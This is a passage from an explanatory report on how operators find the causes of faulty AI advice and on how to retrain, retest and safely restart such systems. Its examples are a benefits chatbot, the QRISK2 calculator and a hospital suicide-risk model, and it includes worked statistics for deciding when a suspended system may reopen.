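A defence against penalties would help the woman with the tax bill, though she would probably still owe the tax. It would not help someone whom a chatbot wrongly told not to claim a benefit, because that person faces no penalty. That person needs the agency to accept a late claim and backdate it. Where the law already lets officials do this, an agency could promise in advance to do it for anyone with a dated record of the wrong answer. The promise would create no new entitlement, since it would cover only people who had qualified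 all along.

### Finding the cause before a return

A system can return to service while the operator is still repairing past advice, as QRISK2 did. The operator first has to know what went wrong, because the obvious fix may address the wrong problem.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model that predicts suicidal behaviour at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In its first year, the hospital typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one at risk. That number jumped in February 2021, after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the monthly median from then on was 136. In the original group it was still about 22. Staff who saw only the overall figure might have rebuilt a model that still worked as before for the original patients, instead of deciding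 whether to use it on the new ones.

The same cause may have affected other systems. When the MHRA suspended QRISK2 in SystmOne, it investigated whether other tools in the software had similar faults. If the example chatbot held an old page on savings because nobody had arranged to update its documents, its pages on housing may be out of date too.

### When retraining makes predictions worse

If a risk score's probabilities no longer match what happens to patients, its owner can recalibrate or retrain the model. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities but keeps most of what the model has learned. For example, if patients with a score of 8% now deteriorate 12% of the time, the owner can adjust the model to give them 12%. Retraining fits the model again using recent records. Davis and colleagues warn that a retrained model may fit those records too closely and may be no more accurate than a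 recalibrated one. A hospital that rents a model may be unable to do either, because some licences forbid it.

The intensive-care simulation that ACP Internist reported gives another reason for caution. In it, a model for predicting deaths got worse after a single retraining on records that its own use had altered. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, researchers there and at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai based the simulation on admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston.

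The researchers also simulated running that model alongside one for kidney injury, and each reduced the other's accuracy by 1% to 28%. If doctors act on a warning about a patient's kidneys, her risk of death falls, so a prediction based on her earlier condition is out of date.

The researchers advise developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at each hospital before carrying it out. A hospital could also test the retrained model against the old one on records from before either was in use. A suspension may provide more records that the model has not influenced, since doctors cannot act on predictions they don't see.

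Operators can run into a related problem if they train a chatbot on its own past conversations. The example chatbot's conversations from April contain the old savings limit hundreds of times, so staff would have to remove or correct those answers before using the conversations for training.

### Testing, reopening and signing

Before the corrected chatbot reopens, staff should retest it on every question that led to a documented error, using the user's own words and many rewordings. Some rewordings should leave out details, as users' first messages often do. If an error occurs one time in ten, staff need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If a documented error recurs, the chatbot should not answer questions on that topic, however well it does on the rest.

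A correction can also cause errors elsewhere, so staff need a second set of questions drawn from everything users ask. Suppose they put 300 such questions to the chatbot and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 100 serious errors a week if the chatbot gave 10,000 answers a week. When a test finds no errors, the highest rate it can't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of questions.

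The result is good evidence that the fault has gone, because a chatbot with a 3% error rate would pass only about one time in 9,000. It is much weaker evidence about any one topic. About 24 of the 300 questions would concern savings, and even if the chatbot answered all of them correctly, its true error rate on savings could be as high as 12%. The documented errors therefore need their own tests.

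A perfect score would still be a bad condition for returning the chatbot to service. Even when working normally, the example chatbot makes serious errors in 1% of its answers, so it would fail 95% of the time if it had to give 300 answers without one. If the operator allowed up to five serious errors in 300 answers, the chatbot would pass 92% of the time when working normally and 11% of the time with the fault.

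Because some faulty systems will pass, the operator should first reopen to a small share of users, as a circuit breaker does in its half-open state, and review a larger share of answers than usual. It should also explain what has changed. Davis and colleagues note that a short banner may not be enough when a paused model returns. For example, benefits advisers who have learned to distrust the chatbot's answers on savings need to know whether those answers are now reliable.

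One named person should sign the decision to return the chatbot to service. The signed record should include the cause of the errors, the version tested, the test results and the number of errors at which the chatbot will be suspended again. This person needs to understand the benefit rules, or have the written agreement of someone who does, and should not be responsible for the savings the chatbot is meant to produce.

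The record should also show how many people received wrong advice and how many of them the operator has told. After the QRISK2 fault, Britain's health service asked practices for a similar signed count of the patients they had reviewed, but only after the calculator had been back in use for months. Requiring these numbers before a restart gives the operator a reason to start looking for those people while the system is still off.
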